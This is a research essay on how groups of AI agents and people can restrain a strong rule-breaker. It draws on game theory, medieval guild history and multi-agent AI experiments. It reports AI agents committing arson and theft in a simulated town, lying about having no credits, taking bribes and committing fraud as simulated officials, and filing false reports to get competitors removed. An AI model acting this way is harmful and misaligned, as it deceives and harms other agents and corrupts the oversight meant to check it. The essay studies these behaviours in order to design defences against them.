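Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. If their behaviour had spread widely, we would expect the other models to have broken the rules much more often there than in their own towns.

| Violations as a share of all actions | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
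| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's agents behaved far better in the mixed town than in their own. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours, but Grok's agents may instead have been reacting mostly to one another. In their own town, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back, and the fighting escalated. Such a fight would end sooner in a town where fewer agents were likely to retaliate.

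Claude's increase is the main evidence that defection spread, but it comes from a single episode. Flora twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and also burned down the library. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, where an agent's behaviour moves towards the norms of those around it. It looks more like punishment that itself broke the rules, since Kade targeted only the agent that had harmed it.

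The deaths in the mixed town do not show that defection destroyed it either. All ten Gemini agents survived in a town with almost three times as many crimes as the mixed town, while the GPT-5-mini agents died after committing only two.

Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report detailed results for only one run of each. Ten agents that live together for 15 days influence one another constantly, so their thousands of actions amount to one observation of a town. A single run shows that an outcome is possible, but not whether it happens almost every time or only one time in twenty. They also tested only one mixture of models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of Flora and Mira from that of the other agents. Repeated runs with those two replaced by law-abiding agents would be a much better test of their effect.

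### When does a defector stay isolated?

Defection spreads less when other agents can see who defected. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, random errors changed 10% of moves, so a deliberate defection could look like a mistake. When populations started with equal numbers of each attitude, these errors made an aggressive takeover more common in all 18 combinations of model and prompt across the two studies. Willis and colleagues suggest that the errors disguise restrained aggression. Similarly, when Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one round of history instead of three, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

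Some defection is hard for other agents to see. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies of any town. In 18 messages, agents asked for credits and claimed to have none, although the town's records showed that they had some, and other agents could not easily have known whom to refuse.

Making defection visible can help it spread if the defector is doing well. A lone aggressive player in the prisoner's dilemma earns less than its neighbours because they retaliate, so nobody has reason to copy it. If it were too strong for retaliation to matter and its partners kept cooperating, it could earn up to 5 points a round while they earned less than 3 on average. Others might then copy it, even if they lacked its strength, and set off further defections.

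How far one agent's defection spreads depends on how many defectors the conditional cooperators tolerate. Agents that tolerate a few contain the damage, while agents that stop cooperating at the first defection pass it on. In a large group, even a small share of such agents matters. If one cooperator in ten stops as soon as anyone defects, a group with four cooperators has a 34% chance of containing at least one who will, and a group with 63 has a chance of over 99%. A designer could ask agents to tolerate a few defections, but if every agent does, the defector loses nothing by continuing. Agents can avoid this problem by refusing to deal with the defector while still cooperating with everyone else, if they can identify the defector and manage without it.

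## Can weaker agents restrain a strong one together?

Agents that fine a strong defector or refuse to deal with it achieve little unless enough of them act at once. Suppose again that each token the others spend on punishment takes only 0.5 tokens from the strong agent. Cancelling its gain from one defection then takes 27.2 tokens, or 6.8 from each of the other four. Each of them loses 6.4 tokens to the defection, so punishing it more than doubles each one's loss and is not worthwhile in a single round.

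A standing threat is better for the four weaker agents, because they spend tokens on punishment only when the strong agent defects. Each has 32 tokens after a round in which the strong agent cooperates, 25.6 if it defects unpunished, and 18.8 if they punish it. If the threat limits defection to one round in ten, they average 30.7. Always punishing defection leaves them better off than never punishing it, as long as the strong agent defects in fewer than about 48% of rounds.

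The threat is weaker if one of the four drops out. If it does so without warning, the other three spend 20.4 tokens in total and take only 10.2 from the strong agent, which still comes out 3.4 tokens ahead. If they know in advance, they can make up the difference by spending about 9.1 tokens each.

Suppose that a successful punishment requires all four weak agents to join and brings ten rounds of cooperation, worth 64 tokens to each of them. Joining is then worth spending 6.8 tokens on if the chance that the other three all join is above about 11%. But if each of the three has a 45% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is only 9%. A threat that would benefit all four can therefore fail because each doubts that the others will join. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem among the subjects of powerful rulers.

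### Why merchants formed guilds

A medieval ruler could rob foreign merchants or leave them unprotected, and the merchants usually had no army to retaliate with. They could only stop coming, which deprived the ruler of taxes. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) modelled why this was not enough without an organisation to coordinate the boycott. Greif later presented the model with more of the history in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

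In the model, *x* merchants visit a city each year and their trade is worth *f*(*x*). The city taxes a share *τ* of this value and spends a share *c* on protecting the merchants. It can save money by leaving some of them unprotected. If only the victims stay away afterwards, the city's net gain from cheating a few merchants is proportional to

*c* *f*(*x*) − *γ*(*τ* − *c*) *x* *f*′(*x*)

Here *γ* measures how much the city values future income, and *f*′(*x*) is what one more merchant adds to the total value of trade. When that total is at its maximum, one more merchant adds nothing, so *f*′(*x*) is zero and the second term disappears. The city then gains by cheating a few merchants, however patient it is. This is true even if each victim's friends stay away too, because zero times the number of friends is still zero.

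If all the merchants stay away, the city loses its whole income from trade. Honesty then pays if

*c* ≤ *γ*(*τ* − *c*)

A full embargo works because it makes the city weigh its saving against the average merchant's value instead of the last merchant's.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the difference. When *x* merchants come, the value of trade is *x*(200 − *x*)/100, which peaks at 100 with 100 merchants. At that peak, the city collects 20% of the value in tax and spends 10% of it on protection, so it earns 10 a year. It values each year's income at 60% of the previous year's, which makes *γ* equal to 1.5. Cheating one merchant saves it 0.1.

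| What follows when the city cheats one merchant | City's expected loss of future income |
|---|---|
| The victim stays away | 0.0015 |
| The victim and two friends stay away | 0.0135 |
| 1% chance of an embargo that half the merchants ignore | 0.0375 |
| 1% chance of an embargo that every merchant observes | 0.15 |

Only the last of these outweighs the saving, so the guild can deter the city even if it discovers one such case in a hundred, but only if its members obey.

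Merchants have a reason to break an embargo. While it lasts, few merchants trade with the city, so each one is valuable to it, and the city can credibly promise to treat them well. In the example, up to 50 merchants could safely return, and the city would keep three-quarters of its trade. Announcing an embargo may therefore not be enough, but a guild can make the threat credible if it can also discipline its members. Many guilds had exclusive trading privileges in their home towns, and a member who broke an embargo could lose them. Genoa took its embargo of the Persian city of Tabriz seriously enough that in 1343 a father had to explain to the trade board why his sick son had travelled home through the city. The board acquitted the son because he had carried no merchandise.

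The dealings between German merchants and Bruges fit the model well. In 1280, the Germans and most other foreign traders left the city over repeated abuses, and returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not those of the Germans, whose association could not control German merchants outside the city. In 1284, German towns expelled Bremen's merchants from their associations abroad for refusing to join an embargo of Norway. In 1307, the Germans left Bruges again, this time without the other foreign traders, and won an agreement that the city kept. In 1358, Bruges tried to break another embargo by offering privileges to Cologne. Any town that accepted faced permanent exclusion from the Hansa, the league of German trading towns. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

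Guilds in these episodes may not have needed to punish their own members. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, changed the guilds' strategies in the model and found that an embargo could hold without such punishment, provided that the guild could restrict its membership. In both versions of the model, the merchants need a body that controls something they value. A group of AI agents that share only a message board would have no such body.

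### Divide and conquer

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats limits on rulers as a coordination problem among citizens whose differing interests let a ruler play them off against one another. Bruges used this tactic on a group of towns when it tried to win over one at the expense of the rest.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, turned Weingast's game into an experiment with one leader and two subjects. The leader can take 6 units from a subject, but 3 are destroyed in the process. It can give 1 of the remaining 3 to the other subject to buy its support. The leader is strong because it fails only if both subjects challenge it. Challenging costs a subject 1 unit whether or not the challenge succeeds.

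In a single round, the favoured subject does best to accept the gift, and the victim then has no reason to resist. If the game continues, the subjects can defend each other. In Weingast's solution, if either subject fails to challenge the leader, the leader exploits both from then on and neither resists. A favoured subject loses 2 units now by refusing the gift and challenging the leader, but avoids losing 6 in every later round. Challenging is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always more than one in four.

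Cason and Mui point out that the leader can also learn from the past. If a favoured subject challenges it, the leader can make an example of that subject by choosing them as its next victim. Leaders in the experiment did this. In nine games from one set of eight-round games, only the favoured subject resisted in the first round and the leader went on to exploit someone in most rounds. In eight of those nine games, the leader chose that subject as its next victim.

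Repetition alone helped less than Weingast's solution suggests. In the later part of the sessions, leaders exploited someone in 92.5% of rounds when groups changed every round and in 67.4% when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds. When the subjects could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist, the rates fell to 75.3% with changing groups and below 45% with fixed ones.

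The favoured subject's message mattered most. Both subjects resisted between 48% and 70% of the time, depending on the version, when both had said they would, but almost never when the favoured subject had not said so. In an earlier single-round version, Cason and Mui also found that talk raised the share of rounds without exploitation from 7% to between 25% and 37%. Their later experiment, in which groups instead of individuals made each decision, gave similar results to the repeated game.

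Anonymity also helped. When the computer reshuffled the subjects' labels each round, the leader could not tell who had resisted. Favoured subjects then challenged 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. Both remedies would be easy to give AI agents, if the strong agent does not control their messaging system.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Agents willing to act together also have to act on the same occasions. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models this with two buyers who pay a seller in advance. Suppose the price is 10, delivery costs the seller 5, and the seller values the next round at 90% of this one. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5. If only that buyer boycotts the seller for the next round, the seller loses 4.5, so cheating still pays. If both buyers boycott, the seller loses 9 and cheating no longer pays.

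The two buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, because a late or partial delivery may ruin one buyer's plans and hardly matter to the other. Neither can predict the other's judgement. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a public institution, such as a court or a council of elders, that classifies each delivery as wrongful or not. The institution cannot punish anyone itself, but both buyers boycott the seller whenever it classifies a delivery as wrongful.

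Each buyer has a selfish reason to boycott on the other buyer's behalf. If one doesn't, the other concludes that the first no longer finds the classification useful. The other then stops boycotting too, which leaves both unprotected. Unlike Axelrod's metanorm, this arrangement does not require anyone to punish those who fail to punish.

The classification doesn't have to match a buyer's own views closely. Suppose the seller has a 20% chance of being able to cheat each buyer in each round. An unprotected buyer still earns 2 a round on average, which it gives up by boycotting. Full protection would add 3 a round. A buyer asked to join a boycott that the other has already started should agree if the institution recognises just 7% of what the buyer considers wrongs. The buyer that starts the boycott gives up two rounds of trade and can't be sure the other will join. If it thinks there is a 50%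 chance of that, the institution must recognise about 31% for starting the boycott to be worthwhile.

Restraining a strong agent together is easier in the model than it would be in practice. In the model, everyone sees every delivery, the institution's answers are always clear, and no buyer makes false accusations. If the answers were ambiguous, a buyer that failed to boycott might have abandoned the arrangement or just read the case differently. Hadfield and Weingast expect a group could tolerate some ambiguity, but they do not prove it. A strong agent could exploit ambiguity by choosing violations that others will argue about.

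The model is still useful here because it does not assume that somebody can already punish the offender. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) criticises much of the research on law for assuming that a government with that power exists.

### Waiting until enough agents are ready

A group can also protect its members from having to punish alone. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups whose members first signal that they are ready to punish, and go ahead only if enough others signal too. The more members take part, the less they lose in total by punishing a defector. A willing punisher in an unwilling group loses only the small amount that signalling takes, so the strategy can spread even when few individuals use it.

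In the five-agent game, the punishment costs 27.2 tokens in total however many agents share it, but requiring a set number of pledges would still help. If nobody pays until all four agents have pledged, no agent can waste its 6.8 tokens on a punishment that fails. An agent also can't leave the others to pay, because the punishment won't happen without its pledge.

That rule also lets the strong agent block punishment by buying off a single member. A member that lets the strong agent defect loses 6.4 tokens a round, so a slightly larger payment would be enough. The strong agent could fund it from the 13.6 tokens it gains by defecting.

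| Pledges required | Cost to each if only that many punish | Members the strong agent has to buy off | Payments needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 2 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 3 | 19.2 |

The strong agent can afford to bribe one or two members, but not three. A group worried about bribery might therefore require only two pledges, though the two punishing agents would then have to spend more than half their tokens. The strong agent might also pay much less than these amounts, because a member that expects enough of the others to take bribes gains nothing by refusing and may accept almost any offer.

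Revealing a readiness to punish can be dangerous. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) challenges Boyd and colleagues' result for the case where defectors can punish back. A strong agent that sees the first pledge to punish it could punish whoever made the pledge, much as the leaders in Cason and Mui's experiment retaliated against subjects who resisted. The agents could avoid this by sending their pledges to a neutral program that keeps them secret until enough agents have pledged.

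### When does a strong agent gain by being bound?

Weaker agents would not need to force a strong agent to follow a rule that left it better off. Medieval rulers sometimes helped foreign merchants organise by letting them hold courts and elect consuls, even when the merchants could not force them to. Greif's explanation is that merchants would not believe the promises of a ruler they could not punish, so the ruler lost trade. Edward I of England complained in 1283 that merchants were staying away because their property was not safe. In 1161, a North African ruler guaranteed the security of Genoese merchants but barely lowered their customs duties. Their annual trade there, which had never exceeded 500 lire, rose to 1,057 lire. Rulers might also have supported guilds in return for a share of their monopoly profits, so this support does not prove Greif's explanation.

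The economist Roger Myerson makes a similar argument about a leader's own supporters. Supporters help a leader win power because they expect a reward, but a leader who has won may no longer need them. Leaders who accept constitutional limits can therefore attract support more easily than rivals who can break their promises without consequence.

In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law* (2021), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky ask when an elite would give up its exemption from punishment. In their model, members of the elite and everyone else repeatedly choose how much effort to make for one another's benefit. People make an effort because they expect others to cooperate in future, or because they fear coercive punishment. The elite can coerce the rest but does not face the same punishments. It therefore makes less effort, and the rest have less future cooperation to look forward to. If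 the same punishments apply to the elite, it works harder, and the others respond by working harder too. The elite gains from equality if the others' effort increases enough.

The five-agent game gives a rough idea of how large it has to be. Suppose that the strong agent gives nothing when exempt and 20 tokens when bound, and that the others give 20 when it is bound. When it is exempt, each of the others gives *g*. The strong agent is better off bound if

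20 + 0.32 × 4*g* < 32

This holds when *g* is below about 9.4, so the strong agent would want to give up its exemption only if the exemption cut the others' contributions by more than half. If the pot tripled contributions instead of multiplying them by 1.6, a fall to 16 would be enough.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky likewise find that equality is more likely when effort is more productive, when the elite is larger and faces limits on how harshly it can coerce others, and when the rest have more political power. Privilege tends to persist under the opposite conditions. Many groups with a single strong AI agent meet those conditions, since one agent is the smallest possible elite and its contribution may make little difference to the others.

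In Hoeft and Mill's experiment, only one player could punish, and that player benefited from the privilege. By the same calculation, a punisher who gave nothing would have been better off accepting limits only if the others had given less than 13.3 tokens each. They gave 16.2 on average, and the punisher's own contributions hardly affected how much they gave. A strong agent has little reason to accept limits when fear of punishment alone keeps the others contributing.

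### What have AI agents shown so far?

*Normative Modules*, which Hadfield co-authored, tests whether a language-model agent can work out which institution a group follows. Sarkar and colleagues placed one GPT-4 agent in a simulated village that did best if everyone harvested the same fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The other villagers followed fixed rules about whom to obey and criticised anyone who did otherwise.

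Some versions of the agent had an added module that predicted, before each harvest, whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise the choice. It gave more weight to chieftains whose judgements matched the villagers'. When all the villagers followed one of several chieftains, the agent with the module chose the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while the agent without it often failed to. In another test, the villagers ignored the only chieftain. With five villagers to learn from, the agent with the module learned to ignore the chieftain too. The agent without it often kept obeying, despite the criticism. This is worrying for groups with a strong member, because an agent without the module might also obey a powerful defector that announced rules nobody else accepted.

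The villagers' criticism was not always a clear guide. In one published conversation, they objected to picking apples because the village needed a more diverse harvest, and then all picked bananas.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Sarkar and colleagues ran each condition three times, and the single learning agent never had to persuade others to act with it. They did not study why agents would accept a loss to punish others, and no villager was stronger than the rest. NormGym, the later test by Li and colleagues, visibly marks every violation, so no agent can break a norm unnoticed. SovSim included a strong agent, but the weaker ones could not punish it or talk to one another. No published experiment appears to have given weaker AI agents a way to coordinate sanctions against a stronger one and measured whether they used it.

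### When the coalition becomes the strong agent

A coalition that can restrain a strong agent can also harm outsiders. After an attack on a single ship, the German towns stopped grain exports to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. The resulting famine forced the Norwegians to make amends, but most of the people who went hungry probably had nothing to do with the attack. Once the Hansa no longer had to worry about its members' security abroad, it used its power to crush competing groups of traders.

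The same embargo shows how much a coalition's power depends on its target needing the group. Norway could not easily get food elsewhere, but a strong agent that does as well outside the group as inside it can leave. Coalitions may therefore find it easiest to punish agents that are already weak.

A coalition may also enforce a rule that doesn't protect everyone. Hadfield and Weingast consider adding a third buyer to their model while a boycott still needs only two. The first two then have no reason to adopt a classification that protects the third, so the seller can cheat it freely. Hadfield and Weingast compare the first two buyers to an elite and the third to a peasant. The outcome changes if the seller can trade with only two of the three in the next round and nobody knows which two. Any of them might then be essential to a boycott, so the rule has to protect all three. A designer could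 create a similar incentive among AI agents by choosing at random, after each violation, which members must punish the violator.

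## Which enforcement rules withstand agents that bribe or misuse them?

Rules that deter ordinary defectors may fail against an agent that bribes enforcers to leave it alone or lies to them to get its competitors punished.

### When agents can buy an exemption

Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, modelled bribery among 100 agents who play a public goods game in random groups of five. A contribution costs 1 and the pot triples. Agents who stay out of the game earn 1. Those who play can follow one of these strategies:

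- cooperators contribute and punish nobody
- defectors contribute nothing
- peer punishers contribute, and pay 0.7 to fine each free-rider 0.7
- funders contribute, and pay 0.7 to a central authority
- bribers contribute nothing, and pay the authority 0.35 to leave them alone

The authority fines every player who neither funds nor bribes it, including cooperators and peer punishers. Agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. The table shows each strategy's average long-run share of the population. In the last column, agents can also fund the authority and punish free-riders themselves.

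| | Mild central fines | Harsh central fines | Harsh fines, with agents that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Funders | 1% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Agents that do both | | | 96% |
| Bribers | 1% | 19% | 0.7% |
| Non-participants | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Defectors | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Cooperators | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |

Harsh fines fail because they drive out the peer punishers, who are the only agents that still punish a briber. In a population of peer punishers, everyone contributes and earns 2. If one of them becomes a funder, it earns only 1.3. The authority then fines the others when they share a group with the funder, which happens to each of them only 4% of the time. Funders therefore stay rare until the fine exceeds about 17, when the others lose more on average than the funder pays. Funders then earn more than the peer punishers and replace them.

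Once everyone is a funder, nobody punishes an agent that bribes the authority. A briber among four funders earns 2.05, while funders in groups without a briber earn 1.3. Bribery spreads until the pot is so small that agents earn more by staying out.

Agents that fund the authority avoid its fines, and those that also punish directly can still punish bribers. A briber among four agents that do both loses 2.8 to their fines and ends with a payoff of −0.75. This protection can weaken because, when nobody breaks the rule, agents that do both earn exactly as much as those that only fund the authority. Agents that only fund can then become common by chance, and bribery can return. Abdallah and colleagues suggest penalising funders who never help to punish, much as some legal systems fine people who do not register for jury duty.

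Abdallah and colleagues acknowledge that the authority does not increase cooperation in this model, and paying for it lowers agents' earnings. Each agent in a population of peer punishers earns 2, while agents that punish peers and also pay for the authority earn 1.3. They suggest that real authorities may have advantages the model leaves out, such as combining many opinions about who deserves punishment.

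Peer punishment works against bribery only if the peers can hurt the briber. In a group of agents that do both, bribery stops being worthwhile once each of them can take at least 0.19 from the briber. In the model, each can take 0.7, so peer punishment would still deter a briber that is somewhat harder to punish than the rest, but not one that peers can barely hurt.

### Enforcers who sometimes take bribes

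The authority in that model accepts every bribe. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019), defectors only sometimes offer bribes, and punishers only sometimes accept them. The population consists of cooperators, defectors and punishers. The punishers pay into a fund for punishment, and cooperators face no fine for not contributing.

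Bribery can help sustain enforcement. Without it, second-order free-riders, who cooperate but don't punish, replace the punishers, and defectors then take over. Bribes give punishers an income that rises with the number of defectors, so punishers become more common when the group most needs them.

The outcome depends on how much a defector expects to lose to each punisher in fines or bribes, and how much that punisher expects to receive from the defector in bribes.

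| Punisher's expected bribe, compared with the defector's expected loss | What happens to the population |
|---|---|
| Larger | It can settle into a stable mixture |
| Equal | It can cycle endlessly between the three strategies |
| Smaller | Its swings grow, or defectors take over |

In one stable example, about 56% of the population are punishers, 25% cooperators and 20% defectors, but the defector pays 0.1 for each bribe and the punisher receives 0.8. If the punisher received only what the defector paid, the expected bribe could never be larger than the expected loss, and the stable mixture would be impossible. Cooperation would at best rise and fall in growing swings, and in a finite group one of these swings would probably eliminate a strategy.

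A strong AI agent might be able to bribe an enforcer with something the enforcer values more than the agent does, such as computing time the agent has no use for. Even then, the enforcer's income would depend on continued violations of the rule.

Liu and Chen (2022), in *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, later found that giving a randomly chosen leader more power to punish usually helped cooperation, even with bribery. This seems to contradict the finding that harsh central punishment backfires, but their model cannot show whether a powerful leader still helps cooperation when bribes reduce the chance of a fine. In their equations, the leader fines agents that bribe just as often as agents that do not, so a bribe is simply an extra expense that discourages whichever behaviour it accompanies more often.

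### Do AI officials abuse their positions?

These models assume corrupt enforcers. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested whether language-model agents become corrupt when they hold public office. Each simulation had 21 to 28 agents acting as government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament. Another language model checked the transcripts for corruption. The table shows the share of runs with at least one clear case of bribery, fraud, favouritism or a similar abuse, for four of the six language models.

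| Model | Central planning | Mixed economy with an elected legislature | US-style federal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the model, except for models that are corrupt in nearly every run. That exception is large, since the corruption rate under the mixed economy ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the model. They suggest that the worst models were capable enough to overwhelm any system, but Claude and GPT-5-mini are more capable than either Qwen model and did better.

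The comparison between systems is also uncertain. Claude's rate was highest in the federal system, even though that system had the most formal checks. But it also had the most agents, and a single abuse by any of them made the whole run count as corrupt. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. The results do show that language-model agents in authority can behave corruptly without anyone planting a corrupt agent among them.

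Bribery also requires both sides to keep their word. In the Hierarchical Game, where agents elect a manager who can punish them, Seyedin and colleagues found that voters broke 39% of the traceable deals that traded votes for favours, and managers broke 33%. An agent has less reason to offer a bribe if the official is likely to take it and punish the agent anyway. More capable models may keep their deals more reliably, including corrupt ones.

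Closing private channels would make bribes harder to arrange and might also raise contributions. Without a manager, agents that could only talk privately contributed in 70% of cases, compared with 92% when they could talk publicly. But weaker agents could no longer plan resistance out of a strong agent's sight, and such planning helped the human subjects in Cason and Mui's experiments.

### False reports against competitors

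Agents can misuse enforcement without bribing anyone if the platform acts on their accusations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- 16 to 64 marketing agents compete for the votes of simulated social media users, under rules against deceptive advertising
- 16 to 64 chatbots answer requests in pairs, and simulated users choose the better answer, under rules against harmful or false content
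- 4 to 20 fishing agents share a lake that can collapse, under rules that require sustainable fishing and honest reporting

Half the agents in each environment were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They prompted others to misbehave, with instructions ranging from winning at all costs to using reports as a weapon.

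When every report led to the reported agent's removal, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors. Compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators.

The same fine-tuned agents reported mostly accurately in the fishery. Overharvesting there leaves less for everyone else, so even a selfish agent gains by having the real violator removed. In the other two environments, removing an honest competitor is just as useful as removing a dishonest one. A platform can therefore trust reports more when the violation harms the reporter. But even in the fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

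### How should a platform weigh a report?

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

- Naive removes every reported agent.
- Checked asks a small language model to examine the reported agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total against the accused, and the model checks the accused only when the total reaches a threshold.
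- EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each further false report reduces the reporter's reputation by more than the last.

An agent with *v* accurate reports and *f* false ones has the reputation

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty)

The penalty is *f* in RepVote and 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*) in EscRepVote. Ye and Steinhardt also analysed an intermediate version with a penalty of 3*f*. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold, so a single report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check.

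Suppose an agent has filed five accurate reports and five false ones.

| How false reports count | Penalty | Reputation | Reports from such agents needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as accurate ones (RepVote) | 5 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 2 |
| Triple | 15 | 7/23 = 0.30 | 3 |
| Triple, and rising each time (EscRepVote) | 45 | 7/53 = 0.13 | 6 |

The rising penalty is meant to stop agents from using accurate reports to make up for false ones. To keep its starting reputation under RepVote, an agent needs two accurate reports for every false one. With triple counting, it needs six. Under EscRepVote, it needs six for the first false report, 12 more for the second and 18 more for the third. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its starting reputation with up to 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 with triple counting and nine under EscRepVote.

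Honest agents also make mistakes, and EscRepVote counts those mistakes against them permanently. An honest agent that is wrong one time in ten has a reputation of 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.36 after 100 and 0.22 after 200. This would hardly matter in a simulation of 15 rounds, but on a platform that runs for months, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose influence unless old mistakes expired.

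### How well did the mechanisms work?

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how well it removed violators while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. They tested every mechanism in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of misaligned agent. The table shows scores for six of these settings and each mechanism's lowest score across all 12.

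| | Fine-tuned: marketing | Fine-tuned: chatbots | Fine-tuned: fishery | Told to misuse reports: marketing | Told to misuse reports: chatbots | Told to misuse reports: fishery | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 | 0.72 |
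| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 | 1.77 |

The Naive rule did worse than chance in five of the 12 settings. The Checked rule helped in most settings, but reporters faced no penalty when their reports were rejected, so a misaligned agent could try again in the next round.

Backfire, which removes agents that make false reports, scored highest when agents were instructed to misuse reports and lowest in the fine-tuned settings. It quickly removes misaligned agents that lie constantly, but when lies are less frequent, it also removes many honest agents that made a mistake or whose accurate reports the small model wrongly rejected.

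EscRepVote never came close to failing and ranked first or second in 11 settings. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of them. But it only ignores liars and never removes them for lying, so Backfire did much better against the most blatant ones. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misuse to expect should probably choose EscRepVote. One that already gets a very large number of false reports might do better with Backfire, at least for a while.

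Small differences between scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four random seeds instead of eight, its score against fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40, up from 2.76. The evidence for counting false reports triple is also thin. With the rising penalty but no tripling, scores were lower in eight of nine settings, but often only slightly, and no experiment tested tripling without the rising penalty.

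The scores also measure only who gets removed, so they are evidence of how accurately a platform can punish. They do not measure how well punishment deters, that is, whether the remaining agents broke the rules less because they had seen others removed.

### Starting with a small sanction

All five mechanisms punish only by removal. The eight principles that Ostrom drew in 1990 from her studies of shared resources suggest a gentler approach. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one principle is that other users or accountable officials should impose graduated sanctions, proportionate to the seriousness and context of the offence. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the principles to AI and includes the requirement that monitors answer to the users. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) reports that Ostrom also found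 that those affected by the rules should set them, and that everyone involved needs an accessible way to resolve disputes.

Graduated sanctions would make false reports less rewarding. If a first offence brings only a warning, an agent can't eliminate a competitor with one false accusation, and an honest agent that the checker misjudges has time to appeal. The agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* had neither protection.

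The drawback is that a violator can profit before the sanctions become serious. In the five-agent public goods game, an agent gains 13.6 tokens each time it defects. Suppose the group gives a warning for the first offence and then fines of 7, 14 and 28 tokens. A selfish agent would defect twice, gain 20.2 tokens overall, and stop before the 14-token fine. If the group forgot old offences, the agent could start again.

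Escalating sanctions like these do not solve the problem of impunity, because the heaviest one must still outweigh the gain from defecting. A strong agent that loses only a sixth as much as others would lose 4.7 tokens to the heaviest fine, so it could profit from defecting in every round.

Unlike the people in Ostrom's communities, some AI agents keep no memory from one session to the next, so a warning may have no effect on what they do later. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, therefore combines deterrence with containment. Sanctions rise from warnings to limits on how often an agent can act, then to suspended privileges and finally a ban. Agents and their operators can look up an agent's status, and at the higher levels the platform notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

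Containment is useful against a strong agent because it does not have to outweigh the gain from defecting. An agent that can submit only one change an hour does less damage even if the limit doesn't deter it, as long as the platform can enforce the limit.

Making monitors answerable to users is hard. Voters in the Hierarchical Game almost never replaced their manager, and an elected monitor could use its powers to buy votes. Abdallah and colleagues' model suggests letting users keep some power to punish violators themselves, so that a monitor cannot fully protect agents that bribe it.

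### Correcting agents instead of punishing them

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tests the Adaptive Accountability Framework on reinforcement-learning agents. The framework combines escalating sanctions with direct control. It keeps a tamper-evident record of what agents do, monitors for a rise in violations, and estimates which agents are responsible. It then reduces those agents' rewards. If an agent persists, the framework installs a small program in it that blocks rule-breaking actions. It can also weaken communication between suspected colluders.

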